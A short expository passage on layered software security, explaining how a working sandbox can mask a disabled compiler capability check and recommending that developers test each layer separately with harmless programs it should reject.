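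A working layer can also hide a broken one. If an update turns off the compiler's capability check, the sandbox may still stop every attack, and users will notice nothing. The system then depends on the sandbox alone, and an administrator who doesn't know this may loosen it, trusting the compiler to provide enough protection. To prevent this, developers can regularly submit harmless test programs that each layer should reject, first with the other layer turned off and then with both on.
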